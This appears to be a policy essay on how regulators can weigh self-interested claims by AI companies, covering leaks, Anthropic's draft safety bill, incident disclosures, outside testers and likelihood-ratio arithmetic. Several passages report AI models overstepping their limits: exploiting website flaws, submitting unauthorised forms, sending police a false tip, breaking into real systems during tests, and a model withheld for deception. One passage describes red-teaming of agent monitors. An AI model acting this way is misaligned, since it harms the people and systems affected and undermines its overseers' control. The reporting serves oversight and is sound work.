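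Some smaller things did change. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and that the White House had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both were close to what he had asked for in September. But he had an interest in presenting them as progress, and the government may have had its own reasons for acting, particularly on the hotline, which it negotiated with Beijing.

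The politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavy regulation and the president to be ready to veto it. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome a lighter bill, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses whatever Cato prefers. Any AI safety law that passes before 2029 will therefore probably be one that the administration, and some of the companies it listens to, can accept.

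## Leaks, private briefings and late disclosures

Companies and congressional staff work out much of the wording of AI bills in private, so outsiders often learn a company's terms only when someone leaks them to a reporter. An anonymous account is harder to assess than a published statement because the reader has to guess who wanted it known as well as judge whether it is true.

### Who authorised it

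The most useful analysis of this problem, *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), concerns the US government. Pozen, a law professor, asked why presidents condemned leaks of classified information when prosecutors had brought only about a dozen cases in 96 years against people who leaked to the press. He concluded that leaks are useful to the people in charge. A president's aides often plant stories by giving them to reporters anonymously with the president's approval. If the government caught every unauthorised leaker, readers would know that any remaining anonymous story was official, so real leaks hide the planted ones. Readers also tend to trust a leak more than an announcement, which makes planting worthwhile.

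Pozen called a disclosure that falls between a leak and a plant a "pleak", and thought this kind was the most common of all. He judged where a disclosure fell by asking how close the speaker was to the president, how well the disclosure matched the president's wishes, and whether the president would have let that person release it in that way. The same questions work for a company. An engineer who copies test results against orders is leaking, and a chief executive who briefs a reporter anonymously is planting. A policy director who has talked to the same reporter for years, and whose boss has never objected, is somewhere in between.

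In reply to Pozen, Sagar (2013) argued that the government tolerates leaks mainly because law, technology and politics keep it from stopping them. A company faces fewer of these obstacles, since it can usually dismiss a suspected leaker without a trial. If its secrets keep reaching reporters anyway, its managers either can't identify the leakers or don't much object to the leaks.

A company can also brief officials in private, or publish bad news when few people are looking, such as on a Friday evening.

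| Route | Who probably wanted it known | What usually stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leak | Someone who lost an internal argument, or an outsider who obtained a document | Whether the leaker left out the parts that help the company |
| Plant | The leaders, who want the effect without the responsibility | Whether they would repeat the claim under their own names |
| Grey zone | A senior person whose aims partly match the leaders' | Whether the leaders knew |
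| Private briefing | The company, but only among people who can act on it | Whether it told other audiences the same thing |
| Disclosure timed to be missed | Possibly nobody: a law, a contract or a reporter's call may have forced it | Whether the company chose the hour |

One article can mix several of these. Pozen described reporters who start with a scrap of information from a leaker, build most of a story, and then take it to the White House, which cooperates to limit the damage. Leading reporters told him they often didn't know how much permission their sources had, so readers are unlikely to work it out.

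At least two of these routes were used around the June controls on Anthropic's models. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the researchers' findings about Fable 5 to White House officials on the day of the order, so Anthropic had little chance to respond before officials acted. The following Monday, anonymous officials gave their side to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026), which blamed personality clashes as well as the speed of the technology. "The immediate crisis was averted but longterm we have a problem," one said. Officials who had imposed a hasty order had a reason to blame the other side's personalities, so government leaks about a company need as much caution as leaks from companies.

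An earlier leak almost certainly went against Anthropic's wishes, since it is hard to see what the company's leaders could have gained from it. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, The Information obtained a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that President Trump disliked the company for not giving him "dictator-style praise". An administration official then told Axios that the memo could wreck the chances of a settlement.

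### The draft bill

On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to congressional offices. Politico's sources were three people with knowledge of the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. Its spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

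Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

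Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. States could no longer make their own rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would keep their child-safety and civil-rights laws.

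In June, Anthropic had publicly asked for a power to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". It proposed a test of "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A risk can be significant long before it is imminent. If a model can help design a pathogen, releasing it creates a significant risk straight away, but a court might not find the risk imminent until somebody had started using the model to design one.

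The June proposal also covered four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that accelerates AI development (Quartz, 2026). The leaked draft left the last of these out of its grounds for blocking a model. The omission is noticeable because the company's chief executive had argued a month earlier, in his first essay on pacing, that AI was speeding up its own development.

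### Critics on both sides

People who usually agree with Anthropic were the angriest. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder has close links with Anthropic, so his criticism carries a little more weight than an opponent's would.

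Both bills contain some of the provisions critics disliked, including the imminent-risk test, evaluators chosen by the developer and preemption of state laws. Their important differences are procedural.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to win in court before blocking a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

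The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This seems right, because a company that pays for an audit by choice will seldom choose the strictest auditor, and nothing in the draft would stop a lenient one from registering. The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators, so it could not fix the problem later. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

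David Sacks, by contrast, attacked the draft for covering too many companies. The two complaints are compatible, since a bill can apply to many companies and still require little of each.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the following weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints much of the reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out the ideas on pacing, he said, because the company was still working out whether and how to put them into law.

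He conceded most on state laws. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut down its models. He also gave a practical reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere.

Cimino wrote that the bar for blocking models "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but defended the court's role by comparing it to urgent workplace safety cases. Mowshowitz replied that officials in those cases can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one critics found in the draft.

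Cimino said the draft had taken its thresholds directly from California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* supports him in part. It found that all current US bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft would also count serious injuries, so its threshold is no higher than the others. But California's SB 53 uses its threshold to decide which dangers companies must plan for and report, and the same threshold is less reasonable for deciding when anyone may stop a model.

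Hashim thinks the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. The June order makes this plausible. But Cimino also said the bill would not replace export controls. If he is right, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from another similar order.

Another possibility is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought could pass rather than the one it wanted, because House leaders were hostile to strict rules. Mowshowitz argues that a draft bill sets the starting point for negotiation, so a weak one invites something weaker. I find his argument more persuasive, though it shows poor bargaining rather than bad faith.

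### Who gained from the leak

The draft had gone to several congressional offices, so the three sources could have been congressional staff, Anthropic employees, or others who received a forwarded copy. An office that supported the FRONTIER Act could gain by discrediting a weaker rival proposal. An opponent of all regulation could gain by setting safety advocates against one another, and an employee who disliked the draft could gain by forcing a rewrite.

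No published evidence suggests that Anthropic leaked the bill deliberately, though it might in principle have wanted to test reactions without committing itself. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as "on the defensive" four days after the leak, and Anthropic had to promise changes to its own text. This doesn't rule out a deliberate leak, since one can backfire.

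In July, Politico's reporters were the first to see the text of another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) appeared on the day the sponsors planned to introduce the bill, and one of them, Representative Ted Lieu, posted the article on his official website. The sponsors evidently wanted readers to see the bill, but there was no similar sign with Anthropic's draft.

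The leaker's identity matters less than usual here because anyone could read the full draft, which the company confirmed. A leaker who releases only selected pages can mislead readers. Anonymous claims without a document are much harder to use. For example, a headline from the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) cited unnamed sources who told Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a Senate bill on advanced AI. Whether that reflects well on Anthropic depends on whether it wanted stricter or looser rules.

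### Incidents on government websites

Anthropic told officials on 8 October that its models had taken unintended actions on external websites, some run by federal, state and local governments. It published its account the next evening, a Friday. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

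Anthropic briefed the White House the day before it disclosed the incidents. A company that hopes nobody will notice its bad news seldom does that, although the timing of the disclosure fits such a motive. The briefing may have made a leak more likely, which would be a reason to publish quickly. Anthropic was also six weeks from listing its shares, and the consequences for the company would have been much worse if investors had learned of the incidents after the listing.

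Officials could fairly complain that they learned the facts only a day before the public did, even though some of the systems belonged to the government. Anthropic's account partly answers this complaint. The company says it had notified every agency involved and withheld their names because some of the affected parties had asked it to. It also judged the incidents less severe than earlier ones and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. Withholding the names protects the agencies but also keeps outsiders from checking whether the incidents were less severe.

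The White House responded the same evening. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration as taking a more active stance after Anthropic's report, while IANS describes a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. So the disclosure changed policy within about a day, which none of Anthropic's essays had done. The disclosure embarrassed Anthropic, but the White House's response also applied to its rivals.

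To judge whether a disclosure is late, one needs to know when the incident happened, when the company found out, and when it told anyone. These dates can be far apart, as Anthropic's earlier disclosures show. On 30 July it revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins. Outsiders probably would not have learned of the incidents if the company had kept quiet, so the disclosure is good evidence of candour.

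In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, which dated from January. Its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found the first three but missed a batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The eight-month delay therefore seems to have come more from an incomplete search than from a decision to hide something, but outsiders can't confirm this because only Anthropic knows exactly when it found each incident.

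Anthropic offered a partial remedy with its September report, an agreement that let METR examine the transcripts and interview employees, who could share confidential information. An investigator with that access could establish the dates. Companies also have no agreed deadline for disclosure. After an incident of its own, OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Until one exists, companies and their critics can reasonably disagree about whether a delay of a few months is caution or concealment.

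### Reports from inside the companies

In late September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters covered the report on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

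Because Jain spoke under her own name, the decision is not in doubt. Her comment could mean that OpenAI had offered the story, or that it had agreed to explain one the reporters already had. OpenAI stood to gain a reputation for acting on its own tests, two weeks after Sam Altman had endorsed a slowdown. Safety staff also stood to gain, since executives would find it harder to reverse a decision the public knew about. Rivals stood to gain because customers might wonder about OpenAI's other models. OpenAI lost sales of a finished product, but not for long, as it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

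On 24 November, Axios published the second, broader report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

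Employees who wanted a slowdown had the most obvious reason to talk. Executives seeking legislation could also benefit, and Amodei published his outline for a law six days later. Anyone selling the companies' products or shares could benefit from news that the companies had something much stronger in reserve. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only five days, so the article might attract some investors and frighten others. Opponents of both companies would also have welcomed it.

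The companies' replies don't show whether they arranged the story. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. A company would probably give much the same answer whether it had arranged the story or not wanted it published. A reader would need to know who contacted whom, what the sources asked the reporters to leave out, and whether any manager knew. Reporters who promise anonymity can't reveal most of this. The sources may also have had different motives.

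The word "many" is also vague, since it could mean thirty people or a thousand. The employees' July statement on pacing made a milder claim, but it is better evidence of what they think because its signatures can be counted. The leak adds that some insiders were worried about particular models that already existed. Whether those fears are justified depends on the test results, which officials can request from the companies without learning who talked to Axios.

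## How a regulator can discount a self-interested claim

Officials rarely learn why a company told them something, or which employee talked to a reporter and what that person wanted, but they can still work out how far to believe the claim. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because of what the speaker gains from it, and probability theory offers a way to calculate how much less. An official estimates how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were true and how likely if it were false, then divides the first estimate by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

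### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer of closed models tells the Commerce Department that a Chinese laboratory trained its new model on smuggled chips. Officials had previously put the chance of this at 30%. The developer wants tighter chip controls, so if the claim is true it will almost certainly report it, say with a probability of 0.9. If the claim is false, the developer might still report it, because it misread its evidence or because nobody can contradict it. If the probability of that is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

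To apply the ratio, officials convert their 30% estimate into odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.64. That is a probability of 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39%, which is nine percentage points higher than before the developer's claim.

Suppose the same story comes from the company that designed the chips, which will lose sales if officials believe it. The company might well keep quiet if the story is true, so its chance of telling it in that case is only 0.5. It would hardly ever tell the story if it were false, so that chance is 0.05. The ratio is 10, and belief rises to 81%. This works even if the chip designer is no more honest than the developer, as long as it has less reason to make this particular mistake.

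An independent test can provide about as much evidence. If a test detects 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, a positive result is 8 times as likely in a real case as in one that isn't. A positive result after the developer's claim raises officials' estimate of the probability that the case is real to 84%.

| What officials learn | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
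|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes a claim that helps it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| The developer says nothing, though the claim would help it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| A company makes the claim against its own interest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |
| The developer makes the claim and a test supports it | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 84% |
| The developer makes the claim and the test finds nothing | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 13% |
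| A company that would make the claim regardless makes it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |

When another developer with the same interest repeats the story, officials may overcount the evidence. If the two companies had reached their conclusions separately, the second claim would be nearly as much evidence as the first, and another likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise officials' belief from 39% to 49%. But the second developer is probably lobbying on the same bill and has heard the same rumours. Suppose that, once its competitor has spoken, it would repeat the story with probability 0.95 if the story is true and 0.9 if it is false. That ratio is less than 1.06, so belief rises only from 39% to 40%. For the same reason, officials should not treat the company statements, memos and reports on Chinese distillation as separate confirmations, since some of them almost certainly drew on the same logs.

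A strong motive can reduce a ratio to 1, as in the table's last row, and belief then stays at 30%. Belief should fall below 30% only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. That is unusual even for a cynical company, because true claims are easier to defend. A motive is therefore rarely evidence that the claim is false, though people often treat it that way.

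Nobody knows these chances precisely. If the chance that a developer would make the claim when it is false could be anything from 0.45 to 0.8, the probability that the claim is true is between 33% and 46% based on the developer's word alone, and between 79% and 87% after a positive test. A good test therefore makes it less important to judge the company's motives correctly, which officials are poorly placed to do. They could improve their estimates by keeping a record of each company's past claims and how they turned out.

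Companies will also learn the method. If officials give extra credit for embarrassing admissions, a company can admit to small faults to be believed about something larger. If this raises the chance of a false claim against interest from 0.05 to 0.25, the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the same admission raises officials' confidence to only 46%. Officials should judge an admission by how much it hurt the company rather than how humble it sounded.

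### Testers from outside the company

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can check claims about what a model does if it has access to the model. By July 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both received a nod from the government before their wide release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) called that unthinkable a few months earlier. But a nod shows only that officials didn't object. Without the test results, an outsider can't estimate the likelihood ratio, which would be close to 1 for a test that nearly every model passes.

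The center also belongs to a department that both promotes and controls American exports, so it is independent of the companies but not of the administration. Testing an American model cannot settle a claim about a Chinese laboratory's plans or where a shipment of chips went.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, is the most experienced private tester. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it free access to their models. Its most persuasive work could have embarrassed the company being tested. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from the safety laboratory Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses.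 When a company invites attacks on its own security and lets the attackers publish their findings, officials have better evidence than the company's own assurances.

METR has interests too. In the six months to August it raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to track whether AI is starting to improve itself, so it would benefit if that question looked important. It also becomes a target as it learns more secrets. Attackers stole one of its access keys this year and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

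The terms of access matter as much as who does the testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto is a problem because officials may not know how many reviews a company has commissioned. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so an approval is four times as likely for a safe model. A company that quietly commissions three reviews and publishes only the best will get at least one approval for 99% of safe models and 49% of unsafe ones. A published approval is then only about twice as likely for a safe model, even though every reviewer was honest. METR partly addresses this problem by disclosing the terms of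 its reviews and listing them by date.

METR's approval also means more because METR sometimes withholds it. In May it concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, criticising among other things the size and framing of a staff survey (METR (2026)). Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

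### What METR could not publish

Anthropic benefits from claiming that AI is now speeding up AI research, because the claim makes its models look valuable and supports the legislation Dario Amodei wants. METR's November assessment is the best check on the claim so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

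The headline estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index of many benchmarks, gave 1.9, while other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent jump look too big, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

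METR relied on more than benchmarks, but readers can't see most of its other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

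*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

An official reading the public version is therefore mostly judging METR's reliability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. This is a reason to trust METR more than if the finding had matched its expectations.

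Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing what made its research faster would help rivals copy it. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the government, which is not a competitor. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A committee could read the report in closed session, but it would need staff who can follow the argument, and the contents could leak.

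### Private papers and penalties

The same work produced an unusually clear comparison of a company's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under two and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

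No sentence in the public report was false, but the report presented an uncertain estimate close to a threshold as a statement that the company was below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Officials who had only the public version would have had no reason to ask whether the models had crossed it.

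Officials can make this comparison without METR. They can compare a company's testimony with its filings for investors, its draft bills and its submissions to other agencies, and ask about each difference. Some differences will be innocent, because a company that writes one thing in June and another in October may have changed its mind or been negotiating, as Anthropic says it was over its draft AI bill. Private documents aren't always truer than public ones, since managers write some of them to impress their boards.

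Penalties for false claims can raise the likelihood ratio. If a company risks prosecution for a false claim, its chance of making one might fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which doubles the ratio to 3. Officials who gave the danger a 30% chance before hearing the claim would then give it 56%. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to an agency, under oath or not, but it does not cover an executive who honestly believes a claim she chose not to check. Penalties can also deter honest companies from speaking. If the chance of reporting a true but uncertain danger also fell, from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio would be only 2.

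A duty to report incidents avoids some of this, because staying silent then breaks the law. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. Embarrassment and lawsuits probably push companies to comply more than the fine does.

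The federal government has no such deadline. Amodei met President Trump at a gathering in late September and did not mention the incidents on government websites that Anthropic would report in October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. If the law set a fixed number of days, officials wouldn't have to guess whether the delay was concealment or thoroughness.

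### Opponents and officials' own experts

Officials can often find someone who would gain by proving a claim wrong. This is easiest when companies disagree in public, as they did over the summer when their leaders sent Washington competing plans for superintelligence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the central dispute as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

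An opponent's silence can also be evidence. Suppose an opponent with access to the facts would rebut a false claim 70% of the time and attack a true one only 10% of the time. Silence is then three times as likely if the claim is true (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so officials who thought the claim 39% likely to be true should raise that to 66%. If the opponent can't see the company's records and would rebut a false claim only 15% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.06 and its silence is almost no evidence. Nvidia is in roughly this position on what Chinese laboratories did with Anthropic's models. Officials should check whether anyone who stayed silent could have rebutted the claim before treating that silence as evidence.

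Opponents are no help on questions where the whole industry agrees, so the government needs its own experts to evaluate the evidence, like the National Security Agency's mathematicians or the CIA economists who read the tail numbers on Soviet bombers. Congress had such experts for technology in general at its Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995.

Regulators struggle to keep experts. An engineer who understands frontier models can earn several times a government salary at the companies she would be checking. If she came from one of them or hopes to join one, officials face a milder version of the same problem with her advice. Her knowledge also goes out of date within a year or so. Still, she is most useful when she asks for tests the company didn't mention, and she can do that without knowing everything the company knows.

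### Foreign availability as a test

For one kind of self-interested claim, the Commerce Department has a formal procedure. An exporter who argues from foreign availability, as Hughes and Loral did over satellites, can ask BIS to investigate. Its regulations set out what the exporter has to show:

- The product comes from a source outside the United States.
- The country that the control targets can actually get it, or makes it itself.
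- Its quality is comparable to that of the American product.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

The exporter has to supply evidence, such as foreign catalogues, manuals, photographs or statements from people who have seen the product on sale. If Commerce agrees, it lifts the control, unless the president decides that lifting it would harm national security. In that case, the government has up to 18 months to persuade the foreign supplier's government to impose a control of its own.

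Commerce used the procedure in July 1989, when Secretary Robert Mosbacher allowed sales of IBM AT-class personal computers to the Soviet bloc because copies from Asian manufacturers were already widely available. The Pentagon objected. American computer makers had argued for this decision, but the department could check their claim by finding out which companies were selling such machines.

The procedure suits Nvidia's argument that Huawei will replace it in China, but Nvidia can't demand it. It applies only to controls that BIS imposes for "national security", and BIS imposed its AI chip rules for "regional stability". Officials could still choose to ask the same questions about quantity and quality. The estimate that Anthropic cites would put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, which is far too little to make a control ineffective. The weaker H20 might well have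 a Chinese equivalent in quality, but Blackwell chips almost certainly don't. So the evidence might support selling the H20 and banning Blackwell chips, which neither Nvidia's nor Anthropic's general argument supports.

The test measures only what foreign companies supply now, but Nvidia's main worry is that export controls will themselves create a competitor. A 1998 study of European satellites would probably have found no real alternative to American ones, and the control it supported would then have helped create one within ten years. A regulator who uses the test has to repeat it every year or two, and should record at the start which foreign sales figures would show that the exporter was right.

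### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

People trying to judge a company's sincerity also look at what it gives up. The largest sacrifice was Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the military use its models without restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

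Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. In March Hegseth formally labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for foreign opponents such as China, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

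Suppose an official thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's public worries about AI are sincere. A sincere company might refuse such a demand half the time, and one that only wanted a good reputation perhaps one time in ten. A refusal would then be five times as likely from a sincere company, so seeing one should raise the official's estimate to 68%, a larger increase than any essay by Amodei could justify.

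The true ratio depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it refused, which may have been much smaller than the loss it suffered. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a modest sum for the company. Its executives later said the supply-chain risk label could cost billions of dollars, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), but they were asking judges to block the label, and a larger estimate helped their case. In April, the judges in Washington accepted only that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and probably some customers and recruits. It is still good evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI and xAI could have won the same admirers by refusing but chose the contracts.

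Their choice doesn't prove that they were insincere. The Pentagon argued that law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, and an executive could honestly agree. Anthropic's sacrifice shows that its leaders care about two military uses of AI, but it isn't evidence that they are right about Huawei's production or the next model's hacking ability. Colonel Lanphier may have sincerely believed his claims about Soviet missiles, which were wrong.

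Judges had to weigh the Pentagon's sincerity as well. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as the company's court brief explains (Anthropic, 2026), so two courts ruled on the designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on 27 August as an unconstitutional punishment for criticism. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Critics test companies' claims the same way, by asking whether a company behaves as if it believes what it says. In May, while its lawyers defended the label in court, the administration was trying to work out how to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

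The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude created a risk covered by the statute. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might withdraw its models at any time because of its "ideological" views. That is a reasonable worry for a military planner, but it depends on Anthropic meaning what it says, because a company that objected only for publicity would be unlikely to cut off a paying military customer. The Pentagon's argument therefore treated Anthropic's principles as sincere, even though the Pentagon had every reason to belittle them.

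The ruling has a drawback for regulators who hope to learn from companies' refusals to comply with the government. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in making this objection, but its point about uncertainty is easy to accept. If refusing the government can bring a label meant for foreign enemies, fewer companies will refuse, though those that still do will be more believable.

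### The cost of dismissing warnings

Most of these checks guard against believing companies too readily, but by October 2026 many people in Washington had become too skeptical of them. Curi's article, whose headline told AI executives to "please shut up", reported that lawmakers and White House advisers saw them as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno had complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers also objected that executives promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

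A company that predicts catastrophe at every launch will do so whether or not the new model is dangerous, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't help an official decide about that model. A specific warning is more useful, such as the companies' report to the National Security Agency that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They would be much less likely to make that claim if it were false, and the agency could check it. An official who has stopped listening to Amodei on the future of humanity should still read that report.

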